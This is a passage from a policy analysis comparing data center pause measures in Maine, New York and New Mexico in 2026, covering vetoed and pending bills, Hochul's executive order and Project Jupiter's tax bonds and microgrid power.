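The energy committee had drafted a version of the bill that dealt with this problem. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* had the same 20 MW threshold and the same end date, but a developer could ask the state's Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. The commission could grant one after a formal proceeding if, among other things:

- the developer had controlled the site before the law took effect, and by then had a binding grid connection agreement or the utility's written confirmation that enough power was available without upgrades at other customers' expense
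- it could promptly sign a construction contract and commit the money
- it would pay the full cost of any grid upgrades the project needed
- the project would not materially raise other customers' costs for electricity delivery or gas, or harm local water supplies

An exempted data center could not have increased its demand without the commission's approval, and even with approval it could have drawn no more than 100 MW from the grid. In one respect this version was tougher than the one that passed, because it froze new state subsidies for all large data centers until November 2027. The commission expected to need about $200,000 for consultants to run the process.

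This looks like a better answer than a pause with no exceptions or an exemption for Jay by name. Loring could have applied on the same terms, and someone other than the developer would have checked the claims about ratepayers. But the commission would have had to judge costs before the council had worked out how Maine should measure and assign them, so an early exemption could have locked in a poor deal.

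It is unclear whether the Jay project would have qualified. JGT2 owned the site, but its operator soon left, so JGT2 might have struggled to show that it could sign a construction contract and commit the money.

### The project stalls and the towns act

On June 11, less than seven weeks after the veto, LaFlamme (2026) reported in *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says* that Sentinel did not intend to go ahead with the project. Sentinel has not publicly explained why. McDonald and others blamed political resistance in Maine. Bruns, writing for a site selection magazine, also attributed the project's collapse partly to hostility to data centers.

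Berry said Sentinel's departure proved that the contract behind the veto was worth little. A defender of Mills could reply that the legislature had scared the company off by coming so close to a pause. No moratorium was in force when Sentinel left, so the law can't have stopped the project, but a company planning to spend $550 million would have noticed that the legislature could try again in 2027. Either way, the contract gave less assurance than it seemed to in April, and Maine gave up a statewide pause for a project that did not start.

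Without a state pause, towns passed their own. Sanford's city council adopted a 91-day pause, and Westbrook and Brunswick were considering moratoriums by the time the governor's council first met in June, according to Mainebiz's *Maine data center council powers up for first meeting*. O'Connor (2026) reported in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* that voters in eight more towns approved restrictions by wide margins on November 3. The eight include North Berwick, whose ban is permanent, and Wiscasset, which had paused its data center talks a year earlier.

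Officials in Brewer, a small city across the river from Bangor, planned for months around a single $1.5 billion project while telling residents that they were not negotiating with developers, according to *Brewer hired a contractor to help write its data center rules* (Turman, 2026). The contractor was also hired to promote the rules to residents. LD 307's tasks included guidance for towns and a review of nondisclosure agreements, and Brewer shows why lawmakers might have wanted both.

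### A new governor and a second attempt

Mills created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council by executive order on April 29, the day the override failed. It has 17 members and almost the same goals as the council in LD 307, so the state lost the pause but kept most of the study. In the same order, Mills directed the state's energy department to work with the Public Utilities Commission on protecting ratepayers without waiting for the council to finish. The commission has since opened a case on how it handles large data centers.

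The council published a draft report in early December. The draft is open for public comment and calls for thorough protections against data centers' effects on the environment, energy and the economy (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The recommended rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). The final version is due by January 29, 2027.

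It will go to a governor who is friendlier to a pause. Term limits kept Mills from running again, and all three candidates to replace her said they would have signed LD 307. Hannah Pingree, a Democrat, won in November.

JGT2 revived the Jay project on November 9 by applying to state regulators for new permits, according to *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026). The next day, Pingree said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers.

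On November 12, Senator Nicole Grohoski and Senator-elect Sophie Warren announced two bills for the new legislature. Warren's would turn the council's main recommendations into law. Grohoski's would revive LD 307's moratorium with the same end date, November 1, 2027 (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). New York already had a pause by then, so Maine could no longer be the first state to have one.

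Grohoski's bill has an emergency clause, so it could take effect immediately if two-thirds of each chamber supports it. That requires 101 votes in the House and 24 in the Senate, compared with the 79 and 21 that LD 307 received. The end date has not moved, so if the bill passed as an ordinary law and the legislature adjourned in June, the pause would start in September and last less than two months.

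LD 307 barred agencies from issuing permits as well as from accepting applications. If the same wording passes as an emergency measure early in 2027, it could stop the mill project in Jay even though JGT2 has already applied. If the bill passes without the two-thirds majority required for an emergency measure, regulators will have until about September to decide on the permits.

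## New York: a bill from the legislature and an order from the governor

On June 4, 2026, five weeks after the override vote failed in Maine, New York's legislature passed a bill imposing a one-year pause on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it. On July 14 she imposed her own pause by executive order, which is the one in force. The order has a higher size threshold than the bill, stops fewer kinds of permit and has no end date. It therefore allows some projects that the bill would stop, and stops a few that the bill would allow.

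### How a three-year freeze became a one-year bill

New York's first proposal, in February, was much stricter than the bill that passed. *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction* (French, 2026) described it as a three-year freeze on state and local approvals, but the text of the bill, S9144 (New York State Senate), would have allowed an even longer one. It would have barred the state and local governments from issuing any permit for the siting, construction or opening of a data center able to use 20 MW or more until 90 days after two agencies had finished new rules.

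The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's air, water and wetland permits, would have written environmental regulations. The Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, would have issued orders to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills. Neither agency could finish before three years had passed, and the bill set no deadline, so the freeze would have lasted at least three years and three months. The one-year length listed for S9144 in the Rockefeller Institute's list of state proposals is that of the bill that replaced it.

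The freeze would have been long because the agencies had to complete each step before starting the next. DEC would first have studied data centers for at least 18 months, with a public hearing in each of nine regions. Both agencies would then have used the study to write their rules, and developers could have received permits only after the rules were written.

The replacement, S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly, appeared on June 1. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett sponsored it, and it combined parts of at least four of Gonzalez's earlier bills (Casper, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*, 2026). Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it a compromise with advocates who had wanted a three-year pause (WAMC, *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Lawmakers had three days to read the 11-page bill, which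 amended five bodies of state law, although much of the material was familiar from the earlier bills.

Both chambers passed the bill on June 4, in the last hours of the session. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports votes of 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* puts the Senate vote at 43–17. The votes fell largely along party lines. According to Newsday, Democratic leaders said they were responding to local governments and residents who felt overwhelmed by the growth in data centers.

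Hochul had not asked for the bill. The week of the vote, the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reported that she had suggested such decisions were better left to local governments.

### What the Act would do

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop DEC from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. The halt would last one year from the day the Act became law. Unlike S9144, the Act would still let local governments issue their own permits.

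The pause would not apply to renewals or modifications of permits that DEC had already issued, or to large data centers that started construction by the day the Act took effect. The Act does not define the start of construction. A developer that can break ground without a DEC permit therefore has an incentive to do so before the governor decides on the bill. The Act's definition of a data center also excludes facilities that a public research institution owns or controls and uses for research.

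Most of the Act's other rules would outlast the pause, and several apply to much smaller data centers:

| Rule | Size of data center | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| No DEC approvals | 20 MW or more | One year from the day the Act becomes law |
| Public hearing in the host community | 20 MW or more | At least three months before any DEC approval |
| Separate rate classes for electricity, gas and water | 20 MW or more | Fully in place by June 1, 2030 |
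| Payments for host community programs | New data centers of 20 MW or more, and expansions that add at least 20 MW | The commission starts work on the program within 90 days |
| Minimum share of renewable electricity | 5 MW or more | One third from 2030, two thirds from 2035, 90 percent from 2040 |
| Prevailing wages, apprenticeships and American steel | 5 MW or more | During construction |
| Energy efficiency goals | 1 MW or more | State agencies set the goals within a year |

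The hearing rule addresses a complaint also made in Monterey Park, that nobody had told residents about the project. An operator would have to give residents 30 days' notice and pay for the hearing. The notice would have to include details of the data center's expected energy use, water use and wastewater, and of every state and local subsidy it had won or applied for.

The rate classes are the Act's main protection for ratepayers. Each utility would have to charge large data centers the full cost of serving them, including any new infrastructure. The commission would adjust their rates every year to make them pay for any increase in energy prices they had caused. This adjustment would be difficult, because it would require separating the effect of data centers on wholesale prices from the effects of fuel costs, weather and other customers. The 2030 deadline also falls well after the pause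 would end. Some customers might get the protection sooner, because the commission could not approve any utility's request for new rates unless the request included the new class.

The host community payments would go toward heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents, and toward local needs such as drinking water systems, broadband and noise control. The labor rules would require prevailing wages, the rates the state sets for public construction, unless the developer signed a project-wide agreement with construction unions.

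DEC would also prepare a report on data centers in the state, covering their power and water use, air pollution, electronic waste, public subsidies and effects on farmland. The report would include noise levels at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile. DEC would have to accept comments on a draft for at least 120 days, hold hearings in at least five regions and complete the final version within 18 months.

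The pause, however, would last only 12 months. If DEC took the full 18 months allowed, it could start issuing permits again six months before finishing the study meant to inform them. S9144 also set 18 months for its study, but as a minimum, and its freeze was much longer. Lawmakers appear to have shortened the pause in the compromise without shortening the study to match. They could still extend the pause in 2027, or DEC could finish the study early.

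### What the executive order does

According to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), Hochul's staff said she chose an executive order because it was the fastest way to act, and that she was still negotiating with lawmakers over the bill, which one staff member called complicated. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says lawyers compared the order to her handling of New York City's congestion charge in 2024, when she also used executive action to change a policy the legislature had passed.

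Executive Order 62 covers data centers that use or could use 50 MW or more. It directs DEC to hold all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand these data centers, including applications that arrive after July 14. DEC continues to process applications that it determined to be complete before that date. An application is complete when DEC has the information it needs for its review, so DEC may still refuse the permit.

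The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Research includes quantum computing and biomedical work, and the education exemption covers accredited colleges and universities as well as Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

The order also doesn't affect local permits. A town can still approve or refuse a data center, or keep its own moratorium, like the six-month one Lysander adopted in May. But a developer with a town's approval usually can't build if the project also needs a state permit that DEC has put on hold.

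Some projects do not need a discretionary permit from DEC. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* points out that developers can still register equipment with DEC or apply for coverage under an existing general permit, which sets standard conditions for a whole category of activity. These approvals are "ministerial", meaning DEC must grant them to anyone who meets the conditions. In principle, a developer could build a data center of several hundred megawatts during the pause by designing it to need no other DEC approval. That may be hard at this size because of the number of backup generators required. The Act would close most of this gap by barring registrations and every "other form of approval" as well as permits.

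The order's higher threshold probably matters more. A 49.9 MW data center like the one once planned in Monterey Park, for example, would fall under the Act but not the order. Davis Polk advises clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they can get below 50 MW. Dividing a campus into smaller buildings wouldn't work, because the order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites together.

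### One year is an estimate

Hochul's order sets no time limit. The hold on permits ends only when the Department of Public Service, which works for the utility commission, finishes a statewide environmental study, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) confirms that the order gives the department no deadline. Hochul has said she expects the process to take about a year. Many reports wrongly describe the order as a one-year moratorium, and ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) says that it blocks large data centers "for up to a year".

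The study is a generic environmental impact statement, which covers a whole class of projects instead of a single site. It must assess energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and any disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must take public comments and hold a hearing, then publish a final version with a formal statement of its findings.

A year seems optimistic. The legislature gave DEC up to 18 months for a similar study in the Act and at least 18 months in S9144. If the department needed 18 months, the hold would last until mid-January 2028. A lawsuit over the study or a change of priorities could delay it further, and DEC would have no deadline for resuming work on developers' applications. But Hochul can push her agencies to move quickly, and she can amend or withdraw the order at any time.

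The order has one advantage over the Act, in that permits can't resume until the study is finished. Kelles, who sponsored the three-year bill in the Assembly, welcomed this feature in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. But S9144 would have required the state to adopt new rules before the hold ended, and the order does not. DEC could therefore thoroughly document the damage data centers cause and still resume permitting under the same standards as before.

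### The queue and the cost of the grid

The order justifies the pause partly by citing the nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests in New York's interconnection queue as of May 2026, more than 8,000 MW of which had joined in 2025. Twelve thousand megawatts is the average demand of about 10 million American homes.

Three months earlier, the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) had reported almost the same numbers, with 11,900 MW in the queue in February and more than 8,300 MW added in 2025. But it attributes this load to "large load projects", which can include factories, so data centers' share may be smaller than the governor's order implies. The commission also warned of speculative and duplicate requests. But even if developers built only a tenth of the total, the new load would equal the demand of about a million homes.

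New York already requires new customers to pay for grid upgrades that directly benefit them. The commission worries that this rule may not be enough for customers as large as data centers, which may also require new power plants and upgrades to distant parts of the network. State law requires utilities to serve buildings close to their existing lines, so a utility can't simply refuse to serve a data center.

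The commission gives an example of how one customer can raise everyone's bills. Some upstate towns run their own electric utilities and receive a fixed amount of cheap hydropower from the state. If a data center or cryptocurrency mine moves in and the town needs more than that amount, the utility has to buy more expensive power and spreads the cost over all its customers. In 2018 the commission let these utilities create a special rate for such users. The example is good evidence for the concern about bills, but it also shows that regulators can address at least some of the problem through rates, without stopping construction.

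The February order requires the department's staff to hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish a white paper by February 12, 2027, though the commission's secretary can extend either deadline. The white paper will only recommend rules, which the commission must then consider and adopt. DEC's hold on permits does not depend on the white paper. Five months after the February order, the governor directed the department in Executive Order 62 to use this proceeding to examine how data centers connect to the grid, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

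Hochul's order also gave the department until mid-September to form a working group on grid connections and on who should pay for upgrades. Law firms disagree about when the group's report was due. Davis Polk says 90 days after the order, or October 12, while Hodgson Russ says 90 days after the deadline for forming the group, or December 11. The department must also consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. Data centers might have to pay into it in advance for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool. The pool would cover the cost of equipment that utilities build for a data center that never opens or soon closes.

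DEC also has 12 months to report on whether its rules for large water withdrawals need to change. The state's economic development agency had 60 days to write a Community Investment Framework, a guide to the benefits that towns can ask for when they negotiate with developers. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* reports that the agency has since issued a policy outline. The order leaves these benefits to negotiation, whereas the Act would make developers pay for some of them.

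### Three projects under both measures

Suppose three developers each need a discretionary permit from DEC, such as one for backup generator exhaust, and none has begun construction. The university project appears twice because its treatment depends on who owns it.

| Project | Under the executive order | Under the Act, if it became law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW commercial data center | Can receive its permit | Waits one year |
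| 300 MW commercial data center with an application DEC found complete before July 14 | DEC continues its review | Waits one year, unless DEC issues the permit before the Act takes effect |
| 60 MW research computing center at a public university | Exempt | Exempt |
| 60 MW research computing center at a private university | Exempt | Probably waits one year |

The 30 MW data center would use about as much power as 25,000 homes. It is too small for the order to cover but exceeds the Act's 20 MW threshold. Its developer can build now, but a compromise between Hochul and the legislature could lower the order's threshold before DEC issues the permit.

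The order lets the 300 MW data center's application proceed because it was complete in time, even though the data center is ten times larger and would put far more strain on the grid. The Act has no exemption for complete applications. It applies unless construction has started, and this developer is still waiting for a permit.

Suppose the developer of a different 300 MW project has started building but still needs a DEC permit, perhaps for a later phase, and the permit application was incomplete on July 14. The Act would exempt the project, but the order has no exemption for construction already under way, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). DEC would therefore hold the application until the statewide study was finished.

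The Act does not exempt education or medical care, although DLA Piper also writes that both measures do. The Act's research exemption requires a *public* research institution to own, operate or control the facility. A private university's research center would probably have to wait, and so might a public university's data center if the university used it mainly for teaching or administration. A hospital with a 20 MW data center could also have to wait, although few hospitals need nearly that much computing.

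If Hochul signed the Act and left her order in place, a project would have to satisfy both. The Act would then hold up one of the two 300 MW projects, and the order would hold up the other.

### Jobs, investment and electricity bills

President Donald Trump called the order a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). Business groups in New York also warned that the order could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York State*).

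New York risks losing projects because a company that has filed requests in several places can pick another state, and the order gives it no date to plan around. The Jay project in Maine lost its operator after a pause that never took effect, although the company did not explain why it left.

The jobs argument is weaker for permanent employment than for construction. The utility commission, which wants large industrial customers in New York, wrote in February that data centers often don't bring as many jobs or as much economic development as other strategic industries. A typical hyperscale building has a small permanent staff. Towns could lose more from missing property tax revenue than from missing permanent jobs, and construction workers could lose a year or more of work on each delayed project.

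Construction unions opposed restrictions in Monterey Park and favored the mill project in Maine. In return for the delay, New York's Act would give construction workers prevailing wages and apprenticeships on every new data center of 5 MW or more. A union member could reasonably dislike the Act's pause and still want these labor rules. The order only lists prevailing wages, local hiring and union agreements among the terms a town may try to negotiate.

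The Act's permanent rules could discourage investment more than its pause would. A company can wait out one year, but the renewable energy requirement and the community payments would raise its costs for as long as it stayed in New York. Supporters could answer that other customers will pay some of these costs if data centers don't. Ratepayers lose little when a developer leaves because it would have to pay for its own grid upgrades. This argument is weaker for the payments toward residents' heat pumps and solar panels, which go beyond any cost the data center imposes on the grid.

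Hochul defended the order by saying that progress should not bring higher utility bills, depleted water supplies or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) supported the order and urged her to sign the Act as well. It said that one in four New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills, and that households could end up paying for gas plants and pipelines built for data centers that never open. That fear is reasonable because the queue is large and uncertain.

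Earthjustice also says that New Yorkers pay three times as much for energy as in earlier years. Data centers in the queue can't have caused that increase, because they aren't connected yet. S9144 similarly attributed most of a 13 percent national rise in household electricity rates in 2025 to data centers. The case for acting in New York rests more on future costs than on past ones. This arguably makes it stronger, because regulators can still decide who will pay the future costs.

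### The campaign for the governor's signature

Lawmakers did not accept the order as a replacement for their bill. In late July they still wanted a role in writing the rules (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). A month later Gonzalez urged Hochul to sign the Act because of its broader reach (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). The Act was one of more than 750 bills the legislature passed in 2026, and in early September *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) put it at the top of those still awaiting her decision.

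Hochul had still not signed the Act on December 2, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally for it. Some reports in July wrongly said she had, probably because they confused the Act with her order. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that lawmakers now argue the order does not go far enough, and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want Hochul to sign the Act.

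A comparison of the two measures mostly supports the lawmakers. The order doesn't cover data centers between 20 and 50 MW, and above 50 MW it still allows ministerial approvals. It directs agencies to study rates, water rules and a grid fund, but doesn't guarantee that any of this will lead to binding requirements. The Act would write separate rate classes, public hearings and renewable energy targets into law, so a later governor could not remove them alone, as one could with an executive order.

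The lawmakers' case is less clear on the pause itself, because the order could last longer than the Act's one year, can't end before the study does, and also applies to projects already under construction. Someone who mainly wants to stop the largest data centers until the state understands their effects might prefer the order, while someone who cares most about electricity bills would gain more from the Act. The two are compatible, and Earthjustice and the Act's sponsors want both.

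Hodgson Russ predicted in July that Hochul would probably veto the Act by the end of the year because she had already issued her own pause. The legislature could override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber (42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members). The Act received slightly more votes than that in both chambers in June, even by TechInformed's lower Senate count. But an override would need almost every supporter to vote against a governor of their own party, and lawmakers would have to return to Albany before their term ends on December 31.

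If Hochul signs the Act at the end of December 2026, its pause will run until the end of December 2027, and DEC's report will be due by the end of June 2028. If she vetoes it, the order will stay in force and the debate will continue in the legislative session that begins in January. Hochul has said she will propose legislation in that session on tax incentives for hyperscale data centers and on who pays for the infrastructure they need. Developers may also challenge the order in court, since it is unsettled how far a governor can suspend permit reviews without the legislature.

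## New Mexico's county fights over Project Jupiter and other sites

New Mexico had no statewide pause in 2026, and Doña Ana County has already approved Project Jupiter, the main subject of the state's data center debate. The project is a campus of four buildings under construction at Santa Teresa, two miles north of the Mexican border. BorderPlex Digital Assets and STACK Infrastructure are developing it and plan to generate 2,450 MW on the site, about the average demand of two million homes. Oracle will own the AI chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

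The county commission granted the project a 30-year property tax exemption five weeks after the developers applied. Much of the fight since then has been about the power plant and the water supply, and state officials have more say over both than the county does.

### Five weeks from application to approval

According to Empowerment Congress of Doña Ana County's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), a lawsuit by a local nonprofit and two residents, three companies applied to the county for industrial revenue bonds on August 15, 2025, identifying themselves only as "Entity A", "Entity B" and "Entity C". On August 26 the five commissioners voted 4–1 to hold a hearing. Salas (2025), in *BOCC approve inducement for $165 billion for AI data center*, reported that opponents in the audience held handmade signs, one of which read "You can't drink data". According to the petition, the county published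 a formal notice in the local newspaper on September 3, and 16 days later, on September 19, the commissioners approved up to $165 billion in bonds, again by 4–1.

People at the hearing asked for at least another month. State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a leading opponent, said the developers had threatened to go elsewhere if they didn't get approval that day, according to Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. The application contained a milder version of the threat, describing the location choice as "competitive" and dependent on the bonds.

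Susana Chaparro, the only commissioner to vote no, said the board had received hundreds of pages just days before the vote and that several were missing or blank. The county code allows these bonds only when the county is "fully informed" about the applicant and its plans. The plaintiffs argued that no commissioner could have been fully informed, and asked the court to cancel the approval.

The commissioners had authorized their chair to finalize the agreement after the vote, and it had grown from 359 pages to 1,583 by the time he signed it weeks later. Haussamen (2026), in *Project Jupiter will use more water than previously disclosed*, found that the final version also added the word "potable" to the limit on water use. Heath Haussamen is a local journalist married to a state representative who supports the project, but his reporting on the county's process has been critical.

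The majority had a reason to hurry if they believed the threat. Doña Ana County has low incomes and high unemployment, and a quarter of its children live in poverty. Manuel Sanchez, who voted for the bonds and now chairs the commission, said the county had never had access to this kind of money.

### How the bond works

When a county issues an ordinary bond, it borrows money and repays it from taxes. An industrial revenue bond in New Mexico is mainly a way to give a private project a tax exemption. It usually works like this:

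1. The county issues bonds in its own name, up to a set limit. The $165 billion limit for Project Jupiter is the developers' own estimate of what they will invest over the life of the project.
2. The developers find a buyer for the bonds, often a company connected to them. The county puts in no money.
3. The county takes legal title to the property that the bonds pay for and leases it to the developers.
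4. The developers' rent covers the payments on the bonds. If they stop paying, the bondholders take the loss.
5. Because the county owns the property on paper, the developers owe no property tax on it. They make a smaller payment that they have negotiated with the county.
6. When the lease ends, the developers take over the title and the exemption stops.

The county's bond attorney, Chris Muirhead, stressed that the $165 billion "is not a debt of the county", as quoted in Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt*. The developers also tell residents in a leaflet (Project Jupiter, 2025) that the county spends no taxpayer money. Both statements are correct, but the county gives up tax it could have collected.

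### What the county receives

The developers first offered $300 million in place of property tax and later raised this to $360 million, or $12 million a year for 30 years. Haussamen (2025) reports in *Project Jupiter’s big promises are legally binding* that about $10.8 million of each year's payment goes to the county and the other $1.2 million to three school districts. The $360 million is the total of these annual payments, although Michigan Public lists the two figures as separate benefits.

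Full property taxes would have totaled billions of dollars, according to Michigan Public. The discount depends on how much the property on the site is worth each year, which will vary because the developers will spend the $165 billion over decades and computers lose value fast. If only a tenth of that amount, $16.5 billion, were taxable in an average year, the $12 million payment would be about 0.07 percent of the property's value. At that rate, the owner of a $300,000 house would pay about $220 a year.

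Supporters can answer that the county would collect nothing if the developers built in Texas. The county will also earn a good deal from construction, because New Mexico taxes building contractors' receipts. In a worked example published by the New Mexico Legislature, $17 billion of construction would bring the county about $276 million in gross receipts tax. The county would return $64 million of that to the project as a second incentive and keep $212 million, while the state would keep $414 million. If the example is realistic, the county would get more than half as much from a few years of construction as from 30 years of payments in place of property tax.

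The developers also promised $50 million for local water and sewer systems and $6.9 million in donations, mostly for education and job training. According to the leases, they "intend" to hire 750 full-time and 50 part-time workers within three years of opening, at $75,000 to $100,000 a year. That is far more permanent jobs than a single hyperscale building usually provides, but only one full-time job for every $220 million invested, compared with one for every $5.5 million at the paper mill in Jay, Maine.

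Construction is providing many more jobs for now. Project officials said about 4,400 people were working on the site in October 2026 (Casillas, 2026, *ABC-7 gets behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site*). Just over 600 of them, about one in seven, came from Doña Ana County.

### The microgrid exemption

Project Jupiter would get its electricity from its own microgrid, with no connection to the public grid. The leases include a pledge that the project will not affect other customers' reliability or costs. An off-grid plant makes that pledge easier to believe and removes the main reason New York and Maryland gave for their pauses. But it would also be one of the largest gas-fueled power plants in the state, next to towns that already have poor air quality.

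New Mexico's Energy Transition Act, passed in 2019, requires zero-carbon sources to supply all retail electricity by 2045, and utilities have to meet rising renewable power targets before then. House Bill 93 dealt with utilities' plans for advanced grid technology. On March 20, 2025, after the committees had reported on the bill, Senator Michael Padilla offered a Senate floor amendment on "self-sourced power". The Senate passed the amended bill that day, and the House agreed the next day. The governor signed it on April 9, according to Plural Policy's *Advanced Grid Technology Plans* (2025).

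The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Floor Amendment number 1* (2025) covers microgrids that can generate at least 20 MW and run without the public grid. Until 2035, the electricity they sell does not count as a retail sale under the renewable energy rules, so a gas-fueled microgrid has no renewable target to meet before then, and a utility can buy its power without falling behind on its own target. Under the amendment, a microgrid owner that supplies only its employees and tenants is also not a public utility.

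The rules for 2045 are less clear. The amendment requires all the energy a microgrid "generates and sells" to be net-zero carbon by then. Haussamen first reported that this would force Project Jupiter off natural gas, but later wrote that the law exempts microgrids with no connection to the public grid (Haussamen, 2026). The legislature's analysts, however, describe the 2045 requirement as covering all energy that microgrids produce. The definition of "net-zero" is also generous. A gas plant can qualify if it cuts methane emissions by at least one ton for every ten tons of carbon dioxide it emits.

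The county put the 2045 deadline into its contract with the developers, who would lose their tax exemption if they missed it. This protects the county, but only late in the deal, because by 2045 the project will have had about two thirds of its 30 tax-free years. Senator Jeff Steinborn, who represents part of the county, doubts that the project will operate for 30 years.

### SB 235 passes the Senate and dies in the House

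Steinborn and Senator Antoinette Sedillo Lopez tried to close the exemption in 2026 with Senate Bill 235, the Microgrid Oversight Act. Steinborn said lawmakers had not vetted the 2025 amendment or known a huge data center was about to be announced. Some state officials may have known more, since the governor had signed a memorandum of understanding with BorderPlex in February 2025, a month before the amendment.

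According to *Fiscal Impact Report* (Rodriguez, 2026), the bill would have required new microgrids to get 40 percent of their energy from renewable sources from the day they started, rising to 50 percent in 2030 and 80 percent in 2040. By 2045 they would have had to be fully zero-carbon, without the methane alternative. The Public Regulation Commission, the state's utility regulator, could have shut down microgrids that failed to comply. Utilities could not have raised customers' rates to pay for microgrid infrastructure.

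Project Jupiter would have needed 980 MW of renewable power at the start to reach 40 percent. Haussamen estimates that supplying the whole project with solar power would take 20 to 30 square miles of panels, so supplying 40 percent would take 8 to 12 square miles. The site covers about two. The developers would have had to find much more land, use another source such as geothermal energy, or build a smaller project.

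Padilla warned that the bill would drive this kind of investment out of New Mexico. The state's Economic Development Department, commenting on similar legislation, said companies favor microgrids because they can start quickly, and that new regulatory steps could add years. It also objected that a renewable target would rule out nuclear power. Even the clean-energy trade group Advanced Energy United did not support the bill as drafted, according to its *New Mexico’s Compressed 30-Day Session*, although it agreed that other customers should not pay the costs of large users.

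The Senate passed the bill 22–20 on February 14, 2026, with four Democrats, including Padilla, voting against it. Albuquerque Journal's *Senate passes bill that aims to regulate microgrids in the state* reports that an amendment to exempt three northwestern counties tied 20–20, and the lieutenant governor broke the tie against it. The House sent the bill to its judiciary committee on February 15 and then postponed action indefinitely, according to FastDemocracy's *Microgrid Oversight Act* (2026). The 30-day session had only days left, so opponents in the House could stop the bill without winning a vote.

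### From gas turbines to fuel cells

The developers have changed their power plans several times. *Project Jupiter*, a presentation to lawmakers by Empowerment Congress director Maldonado, described a 700 MW gas plant. By February 2026 the developers planned two microgrids with gas turbines that could generate up to 2,800 MW. News From The States' *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans generating power* reported that on April 27 Oracle and BorderPlex dropped the turbines and diesel generators in favor of a single microgrid of fuel cells.

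Fuel cells also run on natural gas, but they turn it into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. This produces much less of the pollution that causes smog but still releases carbon dioxide. The developers had asked the state for permission to emit more than 14 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, and they now ask for 10.1 million. That is about twice what Albuquerque emits, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026). Oracle expects actual emissions to be 18 to 35 percent below the requested limit, or between 6.6 and 8.3 million tons, because the plant will have spare capacity.

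The residents' lawsuit gives a far higher figure, 46.6 million tons, from a public notice about the original turbines. That figure is hard to reconcile with later reports on the same plan, so the 14 million figure is safer to use. The developers' claims about air pollution also need checking. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) found that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant.

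Representative Nathan Small, who supports the project, gave its opponents some of the credit for the switch to fuel cells. They won that change without a moratorium, although they could bargain over the air permit, which the plant needs to run.

The state Environment Department scheduled a hearing on the permit for October 19, but in August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the case. An environmental group, New Energy Economy, had complained that the hearing officer sped up the schedule and denied its requests for evidence, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court to get permit process*. Salas (2026) reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* that the court unanimously lifted the pause on September 17 and rejected the group's challenge. The state justice department has also been investigating fraudulent public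 comments. The Daily Lobo's *Project Jupiter* reports that some residents said someone had used their names without permission on letters supporting the permit.

Even with a permit, the fuel cells would need gas. In July, Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected official who manages state land, refused for the second time to let a pipeline for the project cross it. She cited the need to slow climate change, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the pipeline has been delayed to February 2027.

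By mid-October the developers had not started building the microgrid, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). In early November the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the permit hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (Gentin, 2026) reported that this was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the process, and that the finished buildings still had no power. Oracle had hoped to switch on the computers by the end of 2026.

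### How data centers use water

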